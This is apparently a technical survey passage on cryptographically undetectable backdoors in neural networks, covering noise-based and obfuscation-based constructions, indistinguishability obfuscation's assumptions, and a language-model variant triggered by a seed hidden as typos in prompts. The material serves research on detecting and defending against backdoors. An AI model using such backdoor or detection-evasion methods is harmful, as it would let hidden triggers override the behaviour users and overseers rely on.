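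The bank could prevent this by rescaling every input to length 1. But anyone who reads the weights could still raise all the features together by adding a small multiple of the average of the vectors gᵢ to the input. With m = d, a change of length 0.1 in that direction raises the average feature from 0.40 to about 0.45, while the key at θ = 1 raises it to only 0.401. The ReLU backdoor therefore has strength below 1, like the Fourier-feature backdoor.

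The same calculation suggests that the honest network can barely classify its inputs. Its output depends almost entirely on the length of the input, and all the inputs have the same length. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) also object that training a single threshold severely limits what such a network can learn.

### Adding noise to a pre-trained classifier

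Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the idea to ordinary image classifiers. The weights of a trained classifier have no known distribution, so *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* creates one by adding Gaussian noise to them.

The construction changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where each column of a weight matrix feeds one neuron. To make the clean reference model, the attacker picks t columns and adds to each an independent Gaussian vector with variance τ² per coordinate (here τ is a noise level, not a threshold). The backdoored model has the same noise plus a random multiple, with variance σ², of a secret sparse direction. After subtracting the original weights and dividing by τ, an inspector has t samples of sparse PCA with θ = σ²/τ². An efficient detector for one such layer would therefore solve sparse PCA, even if the inspector knows the original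 weights.

The paper assumes that sparse PCA is hard when k is at most √d and θ is much smaller than k√(log d/t). This range is much closer to what the reductions cover than the 2022 range, but the assumption still fails at k = √d, because θ = √(d/t) meets the condition and shifts the sum of squared changes by 0.71 standard deviations, as before. The paper's experiments use k = √d. The assumption is more plausible if k is smaller than √d by a power of d.

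The proof for several layers also has a gap. The secret direction in one layer uses only coordinates that correspond to altered columns in the layer before. The paper argues that this does not help an inspector, because the random multiples are hard to recover from the weights. But an inspector who knows the original weights can see which columns were altered and does not need the multiples. There are only ck altered columns, where k is the number of spiked coordinates and c is a small constant. The sum of the squared changes on those ck coordinates shifts by θ√(t/(2ck)) standard deviations. In a network with at least three such layers of similar width, t is also about ck, so the shift is about 0.7θ. The backdoor needs θ to be at least a constant, so this test has a constant advantage, whereas under the theorem the advantage of every efficient test should tend to zero. Adding noise to every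 column would hide which ones were altered.

The paper also has to show that the reference model has no backdoor. It proves that the noise leaves predictions unchanged wherever the original classifier's top label leads by a large enough margin, and it assumes such a margin on nearly all ordinary images. Ruling out backdoors in the reference model would also require this margin on images that contain a trigger, which the assumption does not cover. In experiments, the reference and original models agreed on 97% to almost 100% of test images, and triggers worked about equally often on both.

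The proof that the trigger reaches the output holds only on average, treats one layer at a time, and needs further assumptions about the weights and features. In experiments with three architectures and three data sets, the trigger's average success rate ranged from 61% to nearly 100%. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from reference models, although one reached 0.5 in two of the nine settings.

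Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test, and it does better on some of these networks. The noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the full backdoor often lowered it far more. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.3% to an average of 85.2% on photographs of house numbers, and from 86.8% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The reference models' accuracy varied by well under one point between runs, so an inspector with a labelled test set could identify most of the backdoored models. Because this test is efficient, the theorem implies that it should fail for wide enough layers. At the sizes in the experiments it often succeeds, except on the vision transformer, where accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points.

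### Using a direction the network has learned

Eggen and colleagues criticize the first paper for comparing the backdoored model with a noised version of the original, because training would not produce models with that distribution. The first paper answers that the noised model behaves like the original, so a sound detector has to accept it. This is reasonable if the detector only has to decide whether a given model has a backdoor. But a bank can also refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights. Honest sellers would lose nothing by this rule, and the theorem does not show that such noise is hard to notice.

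Their other objection is that the proof relies on ReLUs, while many modern networks use smoother activation functions. This affects the argument that the trigger's signal survives from layer to layer. It matters less for undetectability, because the reduction from sparse PCA compares only the weights.

The paper's own method takes the activations of two classes of images in a late layer, finds the direction that best separates them, and keeps only that direction's largest entries. It then multiplies the layer's trained weights by a matrix that stretches them along this direction, without adding independent noise. If the weights were independent Gaussian numbers, the result would be exactly the spiked covariance model. But trained weights are not independent and the direction is not random, so the hardness of sparse PCA does not carry over, as the paper acknowledges.

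Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can distinguish weights drawn from the distribution of clean trained models from weights drawn from the altered one, even if the inspector knows θ and the secret direction. Such an inspector can easily measure the variance along that direction and lacks only the variance a clean model would have. The conjecture is therefore more about missing information than computational hardness. It applies only to buyers who cannot train clean models for comparison, and the paper gives no range of θ for which it should hold.

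The experiments use a large spike, which adds 0.1 to the variance along the key in layers with 512 or 768 inputs, whose weights usually have a variance of a few thousandths at most. If the weights in these square layers were Gaussian, a spike only slightly larger than the background variance would show up in the largest eigenvalue, and this one is tens of times larger. The paper argues that training also produces large eigenvalues, so an inspector could not tell a planted one from a learned one. It also merges the altered layer into the output layer before delivery.

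Triggered images reached the target class 85% to 100% of the time on the backdoored models. On the clean models, the same triggers succeeded between 0% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair of classes. For a vision transformer misreading cars as trucks, the backdoor raised the success rate only from 91% to 95%. The comparison probably overstates what the backdoor adds, because the researchers optimized each trigger against the backdoored model, whereas an attacker without a backdoor would optimize against the clean one.

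## Indistinguishability obfuscation: definition, constructions and standing

The white-box backdoors described so far work only for certain kinds of network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes one for any network, provided that honest trainers also obfuscate their models, that is, scramble the code without changing what it computes. The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. iO is a tool that cryptographers have to build, not a hard problem like LWE or planted clique, and the best-supported constructions each rely on three or four hardness assumptions.

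### Two programs for the same function

A talk by Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan on *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (2024) illustrates the definition with two programs that compute x² − y². One squares x and y and subtracts the results, while the other multiplies x + y by x − y. For x = 7 and y = 3, the first calculates 49 − 9 and the second 10 · 4, and both output 40.

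An obfuscator is an efficient randomized algorithm O that turns a program C into another program O(C). It achieves iO if it meets two conditions:

- O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and compute the same function, every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage in telling O(C₀) from O(C₁), even if it knows C₀ and C₁.

So nobody who receives an obfuscated program for x² − y² can tell which of the two methods its author used. The definition treats programs as Boolean circuits, and an author can make two circuits the same size by padding the smaller one with useless gates.

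A table listing the output for every input would hide a program's method perfectly, because equivalent programs have the same table, but a program with 64 input bits would need 2⁶⁴ rows. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, compare iO to a pseudorandom generator. The generator's output only has to look random to efficient testers, and equivalent programs, once obfuscated, only have to look to such testers as if they had a common standard form. Jain, Lin and Sahai also explain that iO almost certainly cannot withstand testers with unlimited computing power, because doing so would contradict a widely held conjecture in complexity theory.

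iO hides only the choice between equivalent programs. If a function prints a password, every program for it reveals the password, obfuscated or not. Even so, Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that iO hides at least as much as any other obfuscator with output of similar size. Suppose another method turns C into C′ and hides some secret. C and C′ compute the same function, so O(C) and O(C′) look alike once C has been padded to the size of C′. And O(C′) reveals nothing that C′ doesn't, because anyone who has C′ can compute O(C′).

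### The stronger definition that fails

Virtual black-box obfuscation would give the much stronger guarantee that whatever someone could efficiently learn from the obfuscated program, they could also learn by running it on inputs of their choice without seeing the code. If such obfuscation existed for all programs, every backdoor that is undetectable through queries would stay undetectable after obfuscation, even to a bank that reads the weights.

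Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their argument starts with two long random strings, α and β, and two programs:

- C outputs β on input α, and 0 on every other input.
- D takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

Anyone who holds the code of both programs can feed C into D and get 1, even after obfuscation, because the obfuscated programs still compute the same functions. Someone who can only submit queries will almost never guess α, and so cannot tell C from a program Z that always outputs 0. But D outputs 0 when given Z, so someone with the code can tell C from Z. Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can protect. For circuits they needed an extra step, because a circuit cannot take a circuit larger than itself as input.

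The argument does not rule out iO. C and Z compute different functions, so the definition of iO allows their obfuscated versions to look different.

### Why iO needs one-way functions

If P equalled NP, iO would exist. An efficient algorithm could obfuscate any program by finding the shortest equivalent one, breaking ties alphabetically, so equivalent programs would have identical obfuscated versions. But iO would be almost useless, because no function would be one-way and there would be no encryption or signatures. The existence of iO therefore does not imply that any problem is hard.

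Combined with one-way functions, however, iO is powerful. For example, the combination gives public-key encryption, which nobody knows how to build from one-way functions alone. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that turns n bits into 2n. The receiver picks a random seed s and publishes t = G(s). To send a message m, the sender obfuscates a program that outputs m if G(input) = t and 0 otherwise. The receiver runs the obfuscated program on s to recover m.

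An eavesdropper cannot distinguish t from a random string of 2n bits, and a random string almost never has a seed. If t had no seed, the sender's program would always output 0, just like a program that does not contain m. iO would make the obfuscated versions of these two programs indistinguishable, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about m. Similar arguments lead from iO to many other cryptographic tools, some of which nobody knows how to build any other way.

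The one-way function can be built from iO and a much weaker assumption. Let Z be a program that always outputs 0, and let f(r) be the result of obfuscating Z with random bits r. An efficient algorithm that inverts f could be used to test whether a logical formula has a solution. The test treats the formula as a program that outputs 1 on solutions and 0 otherwise, obfuscates it, and runs the inverter on the result. If the formula has no solution, it computes the same function as Z, so the inverter should find random bits that turn Z into that obfuscated program about as often as it does when given an obfuscation of Z. If the formula has a solution, no such bits exist. An efficient inverter would therefore solve NP problems in the worst case. As Jain and colleagues report, iO implies one-way functions unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem, at least for infinitely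 many input sizes.

### The candidates that failed

Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate for iO in 2013. They used multilinear maps, which let anyone add and multiply hidden numbers and test whether the result is zero. Most later candidates had either no proof of security or a proof that relied on an assumption their designers had invented for the purpose. Many went through several rounds of attack and repair.

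The most damaging attacks exploited the zero test. When the hidden result is zero, the test yields an equation in the map's secret values that holds over the whole numbers, with no modulus to hide them. With enough such equations, an attacker can solve for the secrets. *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13* extended this method to programs obfuscated with CLT13, one of the three main multilinear maps. Given an obfuscated program that always outputs zero, an attacker could recover the map's secret parameters in polynomial time. The attack broke almost all versions of iO based on CLT13.

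Practical programmers did no better in a 2021 contest for obfuscation methods without security proofs. Jain and colleagues report that attackers broke all 97 entries before the contest closed.

Researchers meanwhile reduced to three the number of hidden factors that the map has to multiply, but the known maps for three factors had the same weaknesses as the others. Maps for two factors, called pairings, did not share these weaknesses, and cryptographers had been using them for years.

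### Constructions from older assumptions

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that needs no new assumption. It relies on four:

- **Pairing groups.** A group with generator g hides a number x as gˣ. Multiplying two elements adds the hidden numbers, and a pairing multiplies them, but only once, because the result lands in a different group. The decision linear assumption is that, given g, gˣ, gʸ, gˣʳ and gʸˢ for random x, y, r and s, nobody can efficiently distinguish gʳ⁺ˢ from a random element. The 2020 version used a close relative of this assumption.
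- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.** The problem is to tell noisy linear equations modulo a large prime from random ones. In LWE every equation has a small error, but here most equations are exactly right and the rest have completely random errors. With ℓ unknowns, the share of wrong equations is ℓ^(−δ) for a constant δ between 0 and 1.
- **Local pseudorandom generators.** These stretch n random bits to n^(1+τ) bits, for some constant τ above 0, while each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.
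- **LWE**, with errors that are smaller relative to the modulus than the Fourier-feature backdoor needs.

The construction starts with the table of all outputs, which hides the program but is far too long. Earlier work had shown that an obfuscator only needs to compress this table slightly, from 2ⁿ to 2^(n(1−ε)) for some ε > 0, because repeated compression leads to full iO.

To make the compression easier, the obfuscator replaces each output with a randomized encoding, which reveals only the output of the program. The encodings need very many random bits, which a local generator can produce from a shorter seed. Because the encodings and the generator both have a simple structure, the remaining task is to evaluate low-degree polynomials on hidden numbers. Pairing groups make this possible for polynomials of degree 2, but each output bit of a local generator must depend on at least five seed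 bits, which requires a higher degree.

LPN bridges this gap. Let σ be the generator's seed. The obfuscator publishes a random matrix A and the vector

b = sA + e + σ (mod p),

where s is a secret vector and e contains the rare errors. Under the LPN assumption, b looks random and reveals nothing about σ. The secret s stays hidden in the pairing group. Since b − sA equals σ + e, it agrees with the seed in nearly every position, so applying the generator to it gives mostly correct outputs. For a generator of degree 5, this calculation involves products of up to five entries of s. But s is much shorter than the seed, so the obfuscator can compute all products of up to three entries in advance and hide those too. A single multiplication of two hidden numbers then gives any product of five.

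The obfuscator also has to correct the outputs that e corrupts. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are wrong. The corrections fit in a 1,000-by-1,000 table with at most 100 non-zero entries, and any such table is the product of a 1,000-by-100 table and a 100-by-1,000 table. Together, the two smaller tables contain 200,000 numbers instead of a million. Each correction is a sum of products of two hidden numbers, so a pairing can compute it without revealing where the errors are.

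This produces a short obfuscated program, but preparing it takes too long for the final steps, so the 2020 construction uses LWE to speed up the preparation. Jain and colleagues later found a faster way to prepare the hidden values, which made LWE unnecessary. Ragavan and colleagues then replaced the local generator with sparse LPN, in which each equation is modulo 2 and involves only a constant number of unknowns.

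| Construction | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2020 and 2021 | Pairing groups, large-field LPN, local generators, LWE |
| Jain and colleagues, 2022 | Pairing groups, large-field LPN, local generators |
| Ragavan and colleagues, 2024 | Pairing groups, large-field LPN, sparse LPN |

Sparse LPN does not directly give a local generator because rare errors are hard to produce locally. A bit that equals 1 with probability 1/1,024 must depend on at least ten fair coin flips, and rarer errors require more. Ragavan and colleagues instead choose the error positions directly and store them as a product of two smaller tables, as above. They call the result iO from "2.5 assumptions", since two of the three are forms of LPN.

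Their assumption requires only that some distribution of sparse equations is hard, which leaves open how to choose one. The usual advice is to choose equations that form an expander. But Błasiok, Lou and colleagues found expanding equations, also modulo 2, that are easy, which suggests that expansion alone is not enough.

### Why ordinary hardness is not enough

All these constructions need sub-exponential hardness. In the form Jain and colleagues use, every efficient attacker's advantage must be below 2^(−λᶜ), where λ is the security parameter and c is some constant above 0. A negligible advantage could be much larger than this.

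The proof goes through the program's inputs one at a time. To show that O(C₀) and O(C₁) look alike, it uses a series of hybrid programs that run C₁ on inputs up to some point and C₀ on the rest. Moving that point past one input changes an attacker's advantage by at most a small amount ε. A program with n input bits has 2ⁿ inputs, so the total advantage could be as large as 2ⁿ · ε.

For n = 100 and a total advantage of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ε has to be 2⁻²⁰⁰. If the assumption gives ε = 2^(−√λ), a security parameter of 40,000 is enough, and in general λ grows only as n². But if the assumption gives ε = λ^(−log₂ λ), which is also negligible, λ has to be about 2^(√(2n)), which grows faster than any polynomial in n. The obfuscator would then no longer be efficient.

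Assuming only ordinary hardness, Jain and colleagues can still build functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. The security loss in going from functional encryption to iO may be hard to avoid, because a reduction would seem to need to check that C₀ and C₁ are equivalent, which can take exponential time.

Sub-exponential assumptions are easier to refute than ordinary ones. In 2013 Razvan Barbulescu and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithms in certain finite fields, which ruled out the pairing groups that depend on those fields. In the other groups, the best known classical attacks take time exponential in roughly the cube root of the length of the numbers involved, so sub-exponential hardness is still possible.

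The simplest attack on LPN is to pick ℓ equations, hope that all are correct, and solve them by Gaussian elimination. With ℓ = 10,000 unknowns and δ = 1/2, one equation in 100 is wrong, and the chance that 10,000 random equations are all correct is less than 1 in 10⁴³. All the known attacks that Jain and colleagues survey take at least about 2^(ℓ^(1−δ)) time, which meets the requirement.

OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not threaten the security that iO requires of local generators. Finding a generator's seed is a satisfiability problem with a few variables per clause, so the new algorithm applies to it. But the exponent in the algorithm's running time is only slightly smaller than n, and iO requires only that every attack have an exponent of at least nᶜ for some positive c, however small.

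### Shor's algorithm and elliptic curves

A large quantum computer would break all three constructions. Shor's 1994 algorithm finds x from g and gˣ in polynomial time. An attacker could use it to recover the numbers hidden in the pairing group, including s, and then calculate the seed from the published vector b. The other assumptions would not prevent this, because the construction relies on the pairing group to keep s secret.

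Pairing groups may also have a more immediate problem. They are built from elliptic curves, and the secret weaknesses behind the National Security Agency's December 2026 warning may affect those curves. Outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses extend to pairings or are serious enough to make the decision linear assumption false.

### Lattice constructions and their broken assumptions

LWE is the obvious replacement for pairings, and several groups have tried to build iO from it. They hide the program with homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute an encrypted table of the program's outputs without decrypting the program. The obfuscator then publishes a hint that decrypts the table. The hint must not reveal anything else, but it usually leaks some information about the LWE errors, and plain LWE does not guarantee security under such leakage.

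*Factoring and Pairings are not Necessary for iO* (Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues, 2020) bases its construction on a strong form of circular security. An encryption scheme is circularly secure if it stays secure even when it encrypts its own secret key. Cryptographers already assumed circular security for ordinary homomorphic encryption, but here the scheme must also stay secure despite the leak from the hint. Gay and Pass (2021) used a similar assumption, and Hoeteck Wee and Daniel Wichs used another.

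Hopkins, Jain and Lin soon found counterexamples to the conjectures of Gay and Pass and of Wee and Wichs, in *Counterexamples to New Circular Security Assumptions Underlying iO*. A counterexample here is an artificial choice of components that meets the assumption's conditions but that an attacker can break. It shows that the assumption is false as stated, though the scheme may still be secure with more natural components. Cryptanalysts directly broke a later proposal, the subspace flooding assumption.

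Evasive LWE, which Wee and Rotem Tsabary introduced independently in 2022, was supposed to avoid attacks that use leaked errors. It starts from an LWE sample

b = sB + e (mod q)

and a matrix K with small entries for which BK equals a chosen matrix P. Anyone who has K can calculate bK = sP + eK. Roughly, the assumption is that K is no help beyond this. If sB + e and sP + e′ look random, where e′ is a fresh error, then b should still look random to someone who has K.

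Agrawal, Modi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in *Evasive LWE*. They choose a modulus q that is a multiple of a number p, and make every entry of P a multiple of p. Then sP is also a multiple of p, and the remainder of bK after division by p reveals eK. If p were 1,000, for example, sP would end in three zeros and the last three digits of bK would give eK. Since K is known, an attacker can then solve for e with linear algebra. The assumption's condition still holds, because the fresh error e′ can be much larger than p and hide the fact that sP is a multiple of p.

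Agrawal and colleagues regard such choices of P as contrived, since an honest designer of a scheme would not make them, and they propose restrictions under which the assumption may still be true. The evidence is stronger against the private-coin versions, in which the attacker does not see the random choices that produced P. Brzuska, Ünal and Woo (2024), in *Evasive LWE Assumptions*, used standard LWE to construct counterexamples to three of these versions. In 2025 Jain, Mathialagan and colleagues presented a simple attack that they say rules out all of them. Like the attacks on multilinear maps, it recovers equations in the errors over the integers, which evasive LWE was meant to prevent.

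Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, concluded that counterexamples or attacks existed for every earlier assumption of this kind, and proposed a new one. Their hint is a random matrix showing that a certain ciphertext encrypts zero. The hint looks random on its own, and multiplying it by the LWE samples in the obvious way gives only a ciphertext that anyone could already compute, so the earlier attacks do not apply directly. This is a sensible response to those attacks, but the new assumption has not yet been tested against attacks designed specifically for it.

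Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) show in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that, if LWE is sub-exponentially hard, obfuscating every program reduces to obfuscating pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random. An obfuscator for pseudorandom functions still has to be constructed, but future attempts can concentrate on this one type of program.

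### How far iO is from practical use

Jain and colleagues list an efficient version of their pairing-based construction as an open problem. Much of the recent work on working implementations comes from Machina iO, a lattice-based project team at the Ethereum Foundation. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A function of four bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a table of its outputs would hide the code perfectly and need two bytes per output bit.

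Larger programs are much further from being practical. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace one slow stage of earlier lattice constructions with matrix products, which they estimate makes that stage at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. In the June 2026 revision, the improved stage accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated time to run the obfuscated program. Even if that stage took only one operation, the whole run would take more than 10³³ operations, or over 30 million years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second.

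The scheme's security proof also relies on private-coin evasive LWE and on a new assumption called all-product LWE. To obfuscate general programs, it also needs an idealized model of a pseudorandom function. The construction has some of the best efficiency estimates, but its assumptions are among the least well supported.

The roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO* set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026, and put overall progress at 10%. An input of 64 bits holds only eight characters of text, while a 224-by-224 colour image has about 1.2 million bits. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also describe backdoors based on iO as far from practical. For now, iO matters to the bank because it shows what a dishonest trainer could do in principle.

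### Which ingredients deserve trust

| Ingredient | Introduced | Record under attack | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing groups (decision linear) | 2004 | Heavily studied and widely used, but some groups have failed | Broken by Shor's algorithm |
| Large-field LPN | 2009, and 1994 for bits | Known attacks are sub-exponential | No efficient attack known |
| Local generators | 2000 | Extensively studied, and safety depends on the choice of function | No efficient attack known |
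| Sparse LPN | Early 2000s | Studied in several fields, and safety depends on the choice of equations | No efficient attack known |
| LWE | 2005 | The most thoroughly tested of the lattice assumptions here | No efficient attack known |
| Circular LWE with leakage | 2020 | Counterexamples to two leading versions | Plausibly resistant where unbroken |
| Evasive LWE | 2022 | Private-coin versions refuted, public-coin versions need restrictions | Plausibly resistant where unbroken |
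| Circular security with random opening | 2025 | Too new to have much of a record | Plausibly resistant |

The case for iO's security against ordinary computers is fairly good. Cryptographers proposed pairing groups, LPN and local generators for other purposes, so these assumptions were not tailored to an obfuscation proof. Large-field LPN has probably been studied the least of the three. It comes from the problem of decoding random linear codes, which dates back to the 1950s, but researchers did not set out the exact combination of large fields and rare errors that iO needs until 2018. The proof also fails if any one of its assumptions fails, so its conclusion is less certain than the weakest of them.

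The December 2026 warning makes the pairing assumption harder to judge, and anyone who expects large quantum computers should already disregard that assumption. Without it, the lattice constructions would be the main alternative with a security proof, but their special assumptions have usually lasted only a few years before somebody found a counterexample.

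## Backdoors in obfuscated neural networks

The signature backdoor works on any classifier and is non-replicable, but anyone who reads the weights can spot the verifier. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered hiding the verifier by obfuscating the finished model, but concluded that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) are not strong enough. They left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

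The honest and backdoored models compute different functions, since they can disagree on any application that contains a valid signature. Many such applications exist, although nobody without the signing key can find one. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) therefore doesn't cover these two models, because it protects only pairs of programs that agree on every input. A stronger tool, differing-inputs obfuscation, would protect any pair for which nobody can efficiently find a disagreement. Boaz Barak and colleagues defined it in 2001, but in 2014 Sanjam Garg and others gave evidence that it is impossible for general programs.

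Kalavasis and colleagues use ordinary iO and change the trigger instead. Their trigger depends on a stored string. Replacing that string with a random one disables the trigger completely, and no efficient tester can detect the replacement.

### Building the backdoored network

The construction has five steps, and an honest trainer carries out all of them except the third:

1. Train a network f in any way. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier approves an application if the score is above 1/2.
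2. Convert f to a Boolean circuit C that reads the first k binary digits of each input number. If the score changes at most L times as fast as the input, this rounding changes it by at most L/2ᵏ.
3. Add the trigger to the circuit.
4. Obfuscate the circuit with iO.
5. Convert the result back to a ReLU network.

For the trigger, Snoogle needs a pseudorandom generator G that turns λ bits into 2λ. It picks a secret seed s, computes t = G(s), and generates a signing key and a verification key vk. It then splits the input digits into three parts (w, u, σ), where w holds the leading digits of every number, and the low-order digits provide room for a seed u and a signature σ. The new circuit outputs a score c of Snoogle's choice if

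G(u) = t and Verify(vk, w, σ) accepts,

and otherwise gives the same output as C. The circuit contains t and vk, while Snoogle keeps s and the signing key. To clean an application, Snoogle writes s and a signature on w into the low-order digits.

A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take up 640 bits, so a loan form with 20 numbers would need 32 extra binary digits in each. If the leading digits give an income to the nearest dollar, the extra digits would specify it to less than a billionth of a dollar. A bank that rounds incomes to the nearest cent would erase the trigger, even if it didn't know the trigger was there.

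The last step is difficult because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, but a binary digit jumps from 0 to 1. The network therefore evaluates the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input and outputs the median result. Here n is the number of input coordinates, so for a 224-by-224 colour image the network contains about 300,000 copies of the obfuscated circuit.

The theorem behind this conversion assumes that the circuit's output barely changes between neighbouring inputs. The backdoored circuit violates this assumption, because changing one low-order digit of a cleaned application usually invalidates the signature. The backdoor still works because Snoogle's inputs have exactly k binary digits. For such inputs, all but one of the shifted copies give the right digits, so the median is correct.

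### Swapping the stored string

The proof of undetectability is a hybrid argument. It changes Snoogle's model into the honest one through an intermediate model that is used only in the proof.

1. **Replace t with a random string r of 2λ bits.** A tester who noticed the change would break the generator. Given a string of unknown origin, a solver can store it in the circuit in place of t, complete the remaining steps and run the tester on the resulting network. None of this requires s, so the solver's advantage equals the tester's.
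2. **Check that the trigger is dead.** Because G doubles the length of its input, r has a seed with probability at most 2^(−λ), and this needs no assumption. If r has no seed, no input can pass the first check, and the circuit computes the same function as C.
3. **Replace the circuit with C.** The two circuits now agree on every input, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. Converting them to networks gives a tester no further help, because the conversion is a public procedure that anyone could run.

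A tester's advantage is therefore at most

ε_G + 2^(−λ) + ε_iO,

where ε_G is the best advantage against the generator and ε_iO the best against the obfuscator.

The proof as written needs two small repairs. Its intermediate circuit stores G(r), but the argument needs the circuit to store r itself. The proof also applies iO to circuits of different sizes, although iO covers only circuits of equal size. To fix this, the honest trainer would have to pad C with enough useless gates to match the size of the generator and the signature verifier, which the paper's honest procedure does not include.

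Not every one-way function can replace the generator. If Snoogle stored f(s) for a one-to-one, length-preserving function f, every string of that length would have a matching input, so replacing f(s) with another such string could not disable the trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues also consider using a logical formula that has a solution in the backdoored model but not in the honest one. However, finding solutions is known to be hard only in the worst case, and for any formula Snoogle used, some efficient tester would already contain a solution. The generator avoids this problem because Snoogle draws a fresh seed at random.

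The hybrid argument doesn't use the security of the signatures, so the backdoor would still be white-box undetectable without the signature check, but the first customer could copy s into other applications. The signatures make the backdoor non-replicable for the same reason as in the 2022 construction. According to the paper, non-replicability also requires obfuscation, because anyone reading the unobfuscated network would see the secret signing key. This seems to be a mistake, since the circuit contains only the verification key.

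One-way functions are enough to build both the generator and the signatures, so the full theorem assumes one-way functions and iO.

### An honest model that is already obfuscated

The theorem compares two obfuscated networks, one with a backdoor and one without. A bank that expected an ordinary network would notice at once that it had received an obfuscated one, whether or not it contained a backdoor. The result therefore matters only if honest companies also obfuscate their models before releasing them.

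Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their neural networks. Weights can reveal how a company built its model, and sometimes parts of the training data. If obfuscation hid this information, a company could let customers run the model on their own computers. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source. They acknowledge that obfuscation would not stop attacks that need only the model's answers, such as testing whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

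This argument partly assumes virtual black-box security, meaning that an obfuscated model would reveal no more than its answers do. Nobody knows how well iO alone would hide a company's secrets in a neural network.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa object that even the honest models in the obfuscation construction must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes these models more contrived than the networks in their own theorem. The objection is fair, but their theorem excludes most classifiers, and its key only makes two inputs look alike. The obfuscation theorem covers any classifier whose score does not change too abruptly, and its key lets the holder choose the score.

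The bank could also defend itself against this backdoor by demanding a cryptographic proof that Snoogle trained and obfuscated the model exactly as specified. Snoogle could not give one, because adding the trigger is not part of the honest procedure. An honest company could meet this demand with a zero-knowledge proof, without revealing its weights. The same defence fails against the Fourier-feature backdoor.

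Kalavasis and colleagues mention simpler defences, such as adding noise to the input, and reply that a modified attack could get around them.

### Extending the result to language models

In the version for language models, the circuit contains two complete models, an honest one and a malicious one, and uses the malicious one when the prompt contains the secret seed. Text has no low-order digits to hide the seed in, so the paper assumes a steganographic function, which hides a binary message in a prompt, and an inverse that recovers the message. The circuit applies the inverse to each prompt, runs G on the result and compares the output with t.

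The paper does not construct such a function. Its example uses a dictionary of common typos, in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled. The paper notes that a second language model could correct the typos before the prompt reached the first.

The formal definition requires only that the inverse recover the message. The altered prompt need not look natural or keep its meaning, so a function that replaced the whole prompt with a coded seed would qualify. Because the hybrid argument works for any inverse, the theorem guarantees that the backdoor is hidden in the model whatever the steganographic function, but not that the prompts look innocent.

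This version also leaves out the signature check, so the backdoor is replicable. In a classifier, Snoogle signs the leading digits and puts the signature in the remaining digits. A prompt has no such division, and inserting a signature would alter the signed text. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicable backdoors in language models to future work.

The padding also adds a lot of overhead. To match the size of the backdoored circuit, the honest circuit needs as many useless gates as a second language model would take up, unless the malicious model can share most of its parts with the honest model.

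An attacker who can only poison the training labels cannot achieve this kind of security, and Kaneko proves that this is true even with a secret key. A defender with full access can read a key in the prompt or its fixed instructions, and a key can enter the weights only through the labels. The result also covers poisoning of the preference data that developers use to train models on human feedback.

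### A model that only fits its training data

Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) had already used iO for a different kind of fraud in *Spoofing Generalization*. A company publishes a data set and a model that fits it perfectly, and a user wants to know whether the model also works on new cases. In one example, a drug company releases a model that chooses between drugs A and B for each patient. The company has designed the model to choose wrongly for some patients so that it can later sell them drug C. Doctors cannot easily check the model because that would take another clinical study.

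In the theorem, the company tosses a coin to decide which of two models to deliver. The first is right on every valid input, while the second is right on the training data but on only half of all valid inputs, no better than guessing a yes-or-no answer. No efficient tester who has the training data and the model's code can tell with more than 2/3 accuracy which model was delivered. Kalavasis and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the second model as wrong on everything outside the training set.

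The theorem uses specially designed data in which each valid input consists of a random string x, a verification key, a set of random hash functions, and signatures on the hashes of x. Anyone can check that an input is valid, but only the holder of the signing key can create a new one. The correct answer is always 1, but the bad model answers 0 on half of the valid inputs, none of which are in the training set.

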